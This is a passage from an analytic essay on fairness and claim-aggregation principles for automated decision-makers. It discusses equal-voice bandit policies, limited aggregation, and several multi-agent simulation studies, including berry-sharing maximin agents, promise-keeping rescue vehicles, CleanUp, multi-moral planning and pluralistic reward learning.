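*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) contains the same probabilities. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it has to learn. In the multi-agent version, each choice produces a separate reward for each of several people. Suppose two people get 1 from option X and 0 from option Y, while a third gets 0 from X and 1 from Y. A policy that equalises expected rewards chooses X with probability 1/2, one that maximises their sum always chooses X, and a procedurally fair one chooses X with probability 2/3.

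Caiata and colleagues define procedural fairness as equal voice. Let pₖ be the probability of option k. A policy is fair to N people if we can divide its probabilities into individual contributions yᵢₖ that meet three conditions:

- Each person contributes the same total: Σₖ yᵢₖ = 1/N.
- Each person contributes only to their favourite options, meaning those with the highest average reward for that person.
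- The contributions make up the policy: Σᵢ yᵢₖ = pₖ for every option.

If everyone has a single favourite, each option's probability equals the share of people who like it best. The three valley residents like A best and the hill resident likes C best, so the water controller would choose A with probability 3/4, C with probability 1/4, and B with probability 0.

The score of any other policy is the largest amount of probability that fits such a division. When X and Y each have probability 1/2, the person who likes Y can place a full 1/3 on Y, but the two who like X have only 1/2 to share instead of 2/3. The score is therefore 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, compared with 2/3 for always choosing X.

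To find a fair policy, Caiata and colleagues maximise the product of everyone's decision shares. A person's decision share βᵢ is the total probability of that person's favourites. The proof that this works has three steps:

1. Adding a little probability to an option raises the logarithm of the product at a rate equal to the sum of 1/βᵢ over everyone who favours that option. At the maximum, all options in use have the same rate, because otherwise moving probability between them would raise the product.
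2. The average of these rates, weighted by the options' probabilities, is N, because each person adds βᵢ/βᵢ = 1 to it. Every option in use therefore has a rate of N.
3. Credit each person with pₖ/(Nβᵢ) of each favourite option. One person's credits add up to 1/N. Since the rate is N, the credits for each option add up to pₖ, as the definition requires.

In the example with X and Y, the rates are 2/p and 1/(1 − p), and both equal 3 when p is 2/3.

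Maximising the product also avoids some waste. If Ann likes X and Y equally and Bob likes only Y, tossing a coin between X and Y counts as fair, but maximising the product means always choosing Y, which gives both of them a decision share of 1. Caiata and colleagues also prove that, under this rule, no group could use its proportional part of the probability to increase one member's decision share without reducing another member's.

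### What equal voice costs

With rewards of only 0 and 1, equal voice and ordinary Nash welfare choose the same policy. They differ when second choices have some value. In one of the paper's examples, one person gets 1 from X and 0.99 from Y, and a second gets 0 from X and 1 from Y. Nash welfare always chooses Y, which leaves the first person with no decision share. Equal voice chooses each option with probability 1/2, which raises the first person's expected reward by 0.005 and lowers the second's by 0.5.

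Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they think representation is valuable in itself. They imagine two children in a car, one who always gets the second-best seat and one who alternates between the best and the worst. Their rewards may be equal, but only one child ever sits in front. They also cite research in which people cared about being heard even when they got what they wanted. One woman whose traffic case was dismissed left court angry because the judge had not listened to her argument.

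This evidence supports giving people a hearing, which is different from giving each person control over a fixed share of probability. Suppose Ann gets 1 from X and 0 from Y, Bob gets the reverse, and both get 0.9 from a compromise, Z. Under equal voice, a coin toss decides between X and Y, so each expects 0.5. Both would prefer Z to the coin toss, but the rule never chooses Z because it is nobody's favourite. A community that sees voice as a chance to discuss and agree would have good reason to reject this definition of equal voice.

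The paper also proves that equal voice can conflict with equality and with the sum. Suppose one person gets ½ from X and nothing from Y, while two others get 1 each from Y and nothing from X. Equal voice chooses X with probability 1/3, equalising expected rewards requires 2/3, and maximising the sum requires 0, so no policy can fully satisfy any two of these aims. Another theorem shows that neither a Nash policy nor an equal-voice policy need be at least as good as the other on all three measures. These theorems show that conflicts are possible, but not how often they arise. When everybody has the same single favourite, equal voice and the sum agree.

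To see how large the conflicts are, Caiata and colleagues compared six policies on 7,776 artificial problems with 2 to 10 people and 2 to 10 options. They also used the real preferences of 50 people over four options, assigning rewards of 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1 to first to fourth choices. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the best possible:

| Policy | Voice, artificial | Equality, artificial | Total, artificial | Voice, real | Equality, real | Total, real |
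|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Equal rewards | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maximin | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Nash welfare | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Generalised Gini | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Caiata and colleagues conclude that equal voice has the best balance of scores. Their comparison favours it somewhat, because the equality score squares the differences between rewards, which makes them smaller when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If two people's expected rewards differ by 0.3 when they could have been equal, the score is still 0.91, and even the sum scores 0.97 for equality on the artificial problems. The voice score doesn't square anything, so departures from equal voice look larger. The figures for total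 reward are easier to interpret. Equal voice lost 3% of the achievable total on average in the artificial problems and 10% in the real one.

Disagreement made a large difference in the artificial problems. Equal voice, the sum and Nash welfare gave nearly the same policies when people ranked the options almost identically. As disagreement grew, the voice scores of all the other policies fell, except for the one that equalised rewards.

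An agent that doesn't know people's favourites must also learn them. The paper's algorithm treats every option that might still be someone's favourite as a favourite, and it tries random options less often over time. Its guarantee weakens quickly when someone's best options are nearly tied. With the exploration setting used in the experiment, halving the smallest such gap multiplies the main learning term by about seven. The agent may therefore take longest to identify someone's favourite when the choice matters least to that person's welfare.

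### The strongest complaint

Equal voice takes no account of how much anyone loses when another option wins. A rule based on complaints does, and it still avoids adding up losses. One version measures a person's complaint against an option as the gap between it and the best option for that person. The valley residents could have had 10 and the hill resident could have had 6:

| Option | Complaint of each valley resident | Complaint of the hill resident | Largest complaint |
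|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The controller chooses B because the largest complaint against B is smaller than the largest complaint against any other option. It would make the same choice if three thousand people lived in the valley.

The result depends on which options are available. If A is withdrawn, the valley residents' best option is B, and their complaint against C falls from 4 to 2. The hill resident's complaint against B is still 3, so the controller chooses C. Adding A back changes the choice to B, although the controller never chooses A. A defender can say that C gives the valley residents more to complain about when they could have had 10. But an official who wanted B could get it by also proposing A.

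Comparing two options at a time removes this effect here, but it selects C. Between A and C, the hill resident could lose 5 and each valley resident could lose 4. Between B and C, the hill resident could lose 3 and each valley resident could lose 2. A designer who wants to "minimise the strongest complaint" must therefore specify which alternatives people may compare an option with.

The size of a loss can also matter less than how badly off it leaves someone. Parfit asked whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind, or save many blind people from getting arthritis. Going blind may be the larger loss, but anyone we don't help ends up with both conditions. If we would help the many, he argued, we don't believe that preventing one much larger harm always takes priority over preventing many smaller ones. When we do favour the single person, it may be because that person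 would otherwise be worst off.

### Adding up only relevant claims

A rule that considers only the strongest complaint would protect one person from a loss of 5 even if this meant that a million others each lost 4.9. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) defends a compromise called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would not let someone die to spare any number of people a very minor harm. In this view, a claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The decision-maker adds up the relevant claims and chooses the side with the larger total.

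The cut-off comes from what people may do for themselves. Someone may perhaps save their own arm instead of a stranger's life, so losing an arm is relevant to losing a life. A sore throat is not relevant, because no one may let a stranger die to avoid one. Taurek also started from what a person may do for himself, but Voorhoeve uses this permission to decide which claims to add up.

In the water example, the hill resident has a claim of 5 to C rather than A, and each valley resident has a claim of 4 to A rather than C. If a claim of 4 is relevant to a claim of 5, the claims total 12 for A and 5 for C, so the controller chooses A. If it isn't relevant, the controller chooses C.

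Voorhoeve also discusses a proposal to use such a cut-off in public health spending. For conditions above the cut-off, the proposed limit on spending per year of healthy life was €80,000 multiplied by the burden of the condition, measured from 0 (no health problems) to 1 (death). A condition with a burden of 0.5 would have a limit of €40,000.

Patrick Tomlin argued in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) that the leading views of this kind give implausible results when people join or leave the groups. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least half as strong as the strongest opposing claim:

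| Choice | Claims on the left | Claims on the right | Relevant totals | Side chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group of people | Ten of 40 | Five of 60 | 400 and 300 | Left |
| Second group of people | Two of 100 | One of 90 | 200 and 90 | Left |
| Both groups together | Ten of 40, two of 100 | Five of 60, one of 90 | 200 and 390 | Right |

The left side wins each separate choice but loses when the choices are combined, even though it gains more and stronger claims than the right. It loses because the claims of 40 are less than half as strong as the claim of 90 on the right, which makes them irrelevant.

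Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, argues that every view of this kind faces a dilemma. Either a losing group can become the winner by gaining fewer and weaker claims than its rival, or combining two winning groups can produce a losing one. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, disputes that this defeats such views. One possible defence is that people with claims of 40 may insist on them against people who would lose 60, but should give way when someone would lose 90. Adding that person then gives those with claims of 40 a moral reason to withdraw them. This explains why the total changes, but the explanation is harder to accept when the left side has also gained two people with even stronger claims.

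The rule can also produce a cycle. With the same cut-off, five claims of 60 beat one claim of 100, and twenty-five claims of 35 beat the five claims of 60. But the single claim of 100 beats the twenty-five claims of 35, because 35 is less than half of 100. If a rescuer learns of the groups one at a time and cannot go back, the rule leads from the one to the five and then to the twenty-five, even though it forbids choosing the twenty-five over the one directly.

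*Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) raises a related objection about repeated choices under risk. Suppose a treatment cures a headache but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the patient, and each patient thinks the risk worth taking. An agent who treats a million patients should expect about one to die. A rule that permits each treatment therefore permits a series of choices that exchanges roughly one life for relief from a million headaches, which limited aggregation forbids in a single choice.

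In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) replies that the same problem arises even without risk, and comes from combining limited aggregation with certain principles about choice over time. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they conflict with common intuitions about when people may favour themselves. This may be a good defence for a person who makes a few such choices in a lifetime, but it is less reassuring for a machine that makes the same choice a million times, because its designer can predict the combined result beforehand.

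## Experiments with agents that follow different principles

A designer can run a machine in a simulated world to estimate what it will do over thousands of similar choices. The lane-merging comparison did this for one car among identical drivers. Other researchers have built simulations in which agents differ in what they can reach, have promised to rescue somebody, or all learn at once, so that each agent's principle affects what the others can achieve.

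### Maximin agents that share berries

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) placed four agents on a grid with twelve berries. An agent loses health at every step, regains some by eating, and dies if its health reaches zero. It can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent. In the allotment scenario, each agent can pick only from its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. In the capabilities scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees, and short agents only those on the ground.

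One society consisted of ordinary learners, which received a reward of 1 for finding or eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. The other consisted of maximin agents, which received 0.8 for finding or eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. The maximin agents also gained 0.4 whenever they improved the position of the worst-off agent, and lost 0.4 whenever they could have done so but chose another action. Their reward for finding and eating was set lower to keep them from outperforming the ordinary learners just because they received more reward.

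Well-being here is the time an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries. The figures are averages over 2,000 episodes of at most 50 steps:

| Measure | Allotment, ordinary | Allotment, maximin | Capabilities, ordinary | Capabilities, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Well-being of the worst off | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
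| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |

The differences in berries eaten are too small to be statistically reliable. (The paper's text gives the ordinary total for the allotments as 20.60, apparently copied from another row of its table.)

The maximin agents threw berries more often and under simpler conditions, such as whenever they were in good health. In the allotments, the worst-off agent gained 3.64 on average and the total rose by 8.30, so the other three also gained as a group. One reason may be that a new berry grows only after an agent eats one, so throwing a berry to a hungry agent soon adds another to the supply, while keeping it in a full agent's bag adds none. The water controller cannot produce a shared gain like this, because the hill resident can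 gain only if the valley loses.

Each ordinary learner in the study maximised its own reward, so the results show only that some concern for the worst off did better than none. A fair test of maximin against maximising the sum would need another society whose agents earned 0.4 for raising everyone's total reward, and those agents might well have thrown berries too.

The maximin agents also follow maximin only loosely. They receive the same reward of 0.4 for a tiny improvement to the worst off as for a large one, and the 0.8 reward for eating can outweigh the penalty for not helping. Nashed and colleagues rejected mixed rewards for this reason, and Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

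The published settings don't quite fit the results. An agent that starts with a health of 5 and loses 0.01 per step cannot starve within 50 steps, yet many episodes ended early because all the agents had died. A loss of 0.1 per step, which the paper lists among the values tried, would fit better. Woodgate and colleagues report the same pattern for all the values they tried, so the mismatch mainly affects anyone who wants to repeat the experiment.

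### Rescuers with a promise to keep

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulated a rescue vehicle on a grid of 400 cells. Five victims are waiting, and a user assigns one of them to the vehicle. A victim dies if the vehicle doesn't pick them up within 45 time units. The vehicle can carry two people, and a moral rule forbids it from entering any of five 16-cell hazard zones.

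The study compared five kinds of agent on the same 1,000 random maps. In one version, entering a hazardous cell broke the rule but took no extra time:

| Agent | Detours for other victims | Enters hazard zones | Assigned victims rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | Yes | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | 63.3% |
| Duty-bound | No | No | 81.1% |
| Mixed | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | At most one, if the assigned victim can still be saved | No | 81.1% |

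The dutiful agent rescued 1.54 people per map on average, and the mixed agent 1.36.

In the other version, each hazardous cell took six time units to enter instead of one. The amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, because its short route through the hazards had become slow, while the duty-bound agent's stayed at 81.3%. Obeying the rule therefore saved about 19 fewer of every 100 assigned victims when hazardous cells took one time unit, and about 9 more when they took six. The rule was the same in both versions, so any judgment of it based on these results depends on a simulator setting.

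Most of the assigned victims whom the duty-bound agent failed to rescue were probably inside hazard zones. Allowing for overlaps, the zones cover about 18% of the grid. If victims are placed at random, about the same share of them would be in a zone, which is nearly the share the agent failed to rescue. The rule against entering the zones in effect excluded the people trapped there from moral consideration. In the version without the time penalty, the rule also protected nobody, because the hazards never harmed the vehicle or its passengers. A rule against driving into a fire may be a good one, but the simulation would have to include injuries from fire to show why.

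When hazards took extra time, the dutiful agent rescued the most people, even though the utilitarian agent was the one built to improve overall rescue results. The utilitarian agent's score adds 100 for each person delivered and 50 for each person on board. It subtracts 100 for each death, and also subtracts for time and exposure to hazards. Before making a detour, the agent compares its current score with the score it would have just after the pickup. Picking up a victim four cells away adds 50 and subtracts about 4 for time, so the agent makes the detour. If the assigned victim dies twenty steps later, the loss of 100 comes too late to affect that comparison.

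A utilitarian planner that looked further ahead would count that death and refuse many of the same detours, even if it gave promises no weight. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate dimension of moral behaviour, but their dutiful agent checks whether the assigned victim can still be saved, which also gives it a better forecast. Separating commitment from foresight would require maps where breaking the promise saves more people, such as two strangers instead of the assigned victim, because a far-sighted utilitarian would then break it and the dutiful agent would not.

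### Proportional fairness against the sum

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) compared two welfare functions in a game called CleanUp. Seven agents earn rewards by picking apples, which grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. An agent can't pick and clean at the same time, so each does best if the others clean.

In one version, every agent learned to maximise the sum of everyone's expected rewards. In the other, every agent learned to maximise proportional fairness, the sum of the logarithms of those expected rewards (Nash welfare judged ex ante). By the end of training, the proportional-fairness agents together picked about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. The sum agents picked about 40, and two of the seven agents got nearly all of them. The Gini coefficient for the sum agents was near 0.8. It would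 be 0.71 if two agents shared everything equally and 0.86 if one agent took everything.

The sum agents' total of 40 shows that they had not learned to maximise the sum, so it is not evidence that maximising the sum yields fewer apples. Discounting aside, a policy that maximises the total must produce at least as many apples as any other policy, including the one that the proportional-fairness agents found.

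Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that receives credit for everybody's apples gets much the same reward whatever it does, so it has trouble telling whether its own actions helped. The agents then settle into fixed roles, some of which are useless. Under proportional fairness, the learning rule divides each agent's gain by what that agent already expects, so an extra apple counts ten times as much for an agent that expects 2 as for one that expects 20. Dividing this way weakens the signal from successful pickers and encourages the group to try something new when somebody is left behind.

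So a fair objective may be easier to learn, which is useful to engineers even if it has little bearing on ethics. Xu and colleagues want the sum tested with newer learning algorithms. They also want a version with scarcer apples, because seven agents put little pressure on the supply. That version would also be more informative for ethics, since the two objectives conflict most when there isn't enough for everyone.

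The researchers also varied how much the agents cared about each other. Each agent maximised the logarithm of its own expected reward plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the other agents' expected rewards. Groups with α = 0.7 picked the most apples. Groups with α = 1, where each agent gives everyone equal weight, did worst, possibly because of a milder form of the same difficulty in assigning credit.

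A calculation for two players shows another advantage of logarithms. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate. If one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets 1. Cooperation is stable when a player who cares about the other to degree α has no reason to cheat:

log 3 + α · log 3 ≥ log 4 + α · log 1

This holds when α is at least log(4/3) / log 3, or about 0.26. Without logarithms, the condition is 3 + 3α ≥ 4 + α, so α must be at least 0.5. Logarithms always lower the threshold in games of this kind, because they shrink the cheat's gain relative to the victim's loss.

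### Planning under several moral theories

A designer who is unsure which principle is right may want the agent to consider several. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-moral Markov decision process for this purpose. It has the usual states, actions and probabilities, but a set of moral theories replaces the single reward. Each theory has its own kind of record, such as a number for utilitarianism or a yes or no for a ban on theft. The designer can rank the theories or give them equal rank.

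To choose a policy, the agent uses a method that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called hypothetical retrospection. It considers each way a policy might turn out and asks whether the decision would still seem defensible afterwards. Under a given theory, an outcome counts against the policy if both of these conditions hold:

- Another policy could have led to an outcome that is better according to the theory.
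- That other policy also had the better prospects, according to the theory, when the agent made its choice.

The second condition means that bad luck alone doesn't discredit a decision. A policy's non-acceptability is the probability that it ends in an outcome that counts against it, summed over the theories. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. If a higher-ranked theory favours a policy over its rival, lower-ranked theories can't count against that policy in the comparison.

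In the worked example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. If he waits two hours for the next delivery, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Each death has a utility of −10, so the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing.

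| Theory | Probability that counts against waiting | Probability that counts against stealing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.84 (Hal dies) | 0 |
| Ban on theft | 0 | 1 (every outcome includes a theft) |
| Total | 0.84 | 1 |

With the theories at equal rank, Hal should wait, although he will probably die. If utilitarianism ranks higher, he should steal.

The main advantage of the method is that it doesn't require deciding how many thefts are as bad as one death, which nobody knows how to do. But it also ignores how much is at stake. If a hundred patients shared Hal's fate, on average 84 would die if the agent waited and about 25 if it stole. The totals in the table would still be 0.84 and 1, so the agent would still wait.

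The method can also penalise compromise. Suppose the water controller gives the sum and maximin equal rank. Option A is best by the sum and C is best by maximin, so each has one theory against it. Option B is best by neither, so it has both theories against it and comes last. (The paper's general formula counts every better outcome separately, unlike its worked case, and all three options then tie.)

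Kolker and colleagues tested their planner on a longer version with ten-minute steps and a delivery after 200 minutes. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin and a 0.2 chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step once her insulin is gone. When Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the planner chose stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the ban on theft raised this to 0.237, but the planner still chose stealing. When the ban allowed theft with compensation, non-acceptability fell to 0.147 and Hal left as much money as he could.

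The ban on theft determined the result in the short version but had little effect in the long one. The increase of 0.128 equals the chance that Hal avoids arrest and survives two steps (0.8 · 0.4 · 0.4). He usually dies or gets caught before he can steal, and the ban counts only against outcomes that include a theft. A plan to steal therefore seems more acceptable the more likely it is to fail. The plan also helps less than it may appear, since on these settings it saves Hal about 13 times in 100 and kills Carla about 11 times in 100.

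Unlike an ethically compliant system, which may find that no policy passes, this planner always finds one, because some policy always has the lowest non-acceptability. An extension reverses the roles of task and morality by setting a budget for the task's expected cost and looking for the least objectionable policy within it. This keeps an investment system, for example, from bankrupting the firm by giving to charity.

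The planner considers only policies without randomness, on the grounds that randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. This excludes the lotteries that give people a fair chance or an equal voice. The planner also has to compare every outcome of every promising policy, and the number of outcomes can grow exponentially. The insulin test had only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

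### Training on the preferences of several parties

The designers of all these experiments specified the rewards themselves, but developers of language models usually have to learn them from people. Raters choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters disagree, a single reward model combines their preferences in a way that nobody chose.

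Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, illustrate this with two equally large parties and three possible answers, here called X, Y and Z:

| Answer | First party's reward | Second party's reward | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ | ½ |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For every pair of the answers X, Y and Z, half the raters prefer one and half prefer the other. The pooled comparisons therefore rate all three answers equally, and chance may decide that one party gets nothing. If the developers record which party made each comparison, they can learn a separate reward for each party. Maximizing either the product or the minimum of these rewards then selects Y. The sum is still the same for all three answers, so separate rewards help only with a welfare function that takes into account how rewards are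 distributed. Even then, a coin toss between X and Z is as good as Y when judged before the outcome is known.

Zhong and colleagues prove bounds on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one under the sum, Nash welfare and the minimum. They assume that the parties' rewards depend on a few shared features, so data from one party help estimate the rewards of another. To allow for uncertainty, their method maximises the lowest welfare consistent with the data.

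This caution can affect who gets priority. Suppose two parties are each estimated to get 6, but so few members of one party gave comparisons that its true figure could be anything from 2 to 10. Under the minimum, the method treats that party as if it had 2 and favours answers that are safer for it. The party may be badly off, but it may also get this priority only because its members were hard to survey.

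People may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and no reward function can represent such a cycle. For these cases, Zhong and colleagues look for a lottery over answers that does at least as well as any alternative in head-to-head comparisons. If the cycle is symmetrical, the lottery gives each answer a one-in-three chance.

The guarantees assume that developers know which party each rater belongs to and that raters answer honestly. Zhong and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues relaxed the first assumption in 2026 by letting preferences vary with a user's context. The second is harder to relax because, as Kleine Buening and colleagues showed in 2025, this procedure and others like it can give people a reason to lie.

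In the water example, the controller chooses B under Nash welfare. If the hill resident says that B is worth 2 to her instead of 3, the product for B falls from 1,536 to 1,024, below the 1,296 for C, and the controller chooses C. Her true welfare rises from 3 to 6, and each valley resident loses 2.

### From a simulated result to a moral conclusion

Experiments can compare principles reliably only if each agent represents its principle well. One way to check this is to score every agent by every principle. An agent represents its principle poorly if another agent scores higher on that principle's measure, as happened to the sum agents in CleanUp and the utilitarian agent in the rescue study.

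Even with perfect agents, people could dispute the measures. A utilitarian would judge the berry results only by total well-being, while a follower of Rawls would start with the well-being of the worst-off agent. Both figures were higher among the maximin agents, so they would agree about that experiment. If one figure had risen and the other had fallen, the simulation could not have resolved their disagreement.

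Woodgate and colleagues gave their agents an explicit principle because they didn't think that existing behaviour could show how agents ought to behave. Simulated behaviour can't show this either, but it can reveal consequences that a designer had not foreseen. A designer who approved of the rule against entering hazard zones might drop it after seeing how many victims were trapped inside. The designer would still have to judge that leaving them there is worse than breaking the rule.
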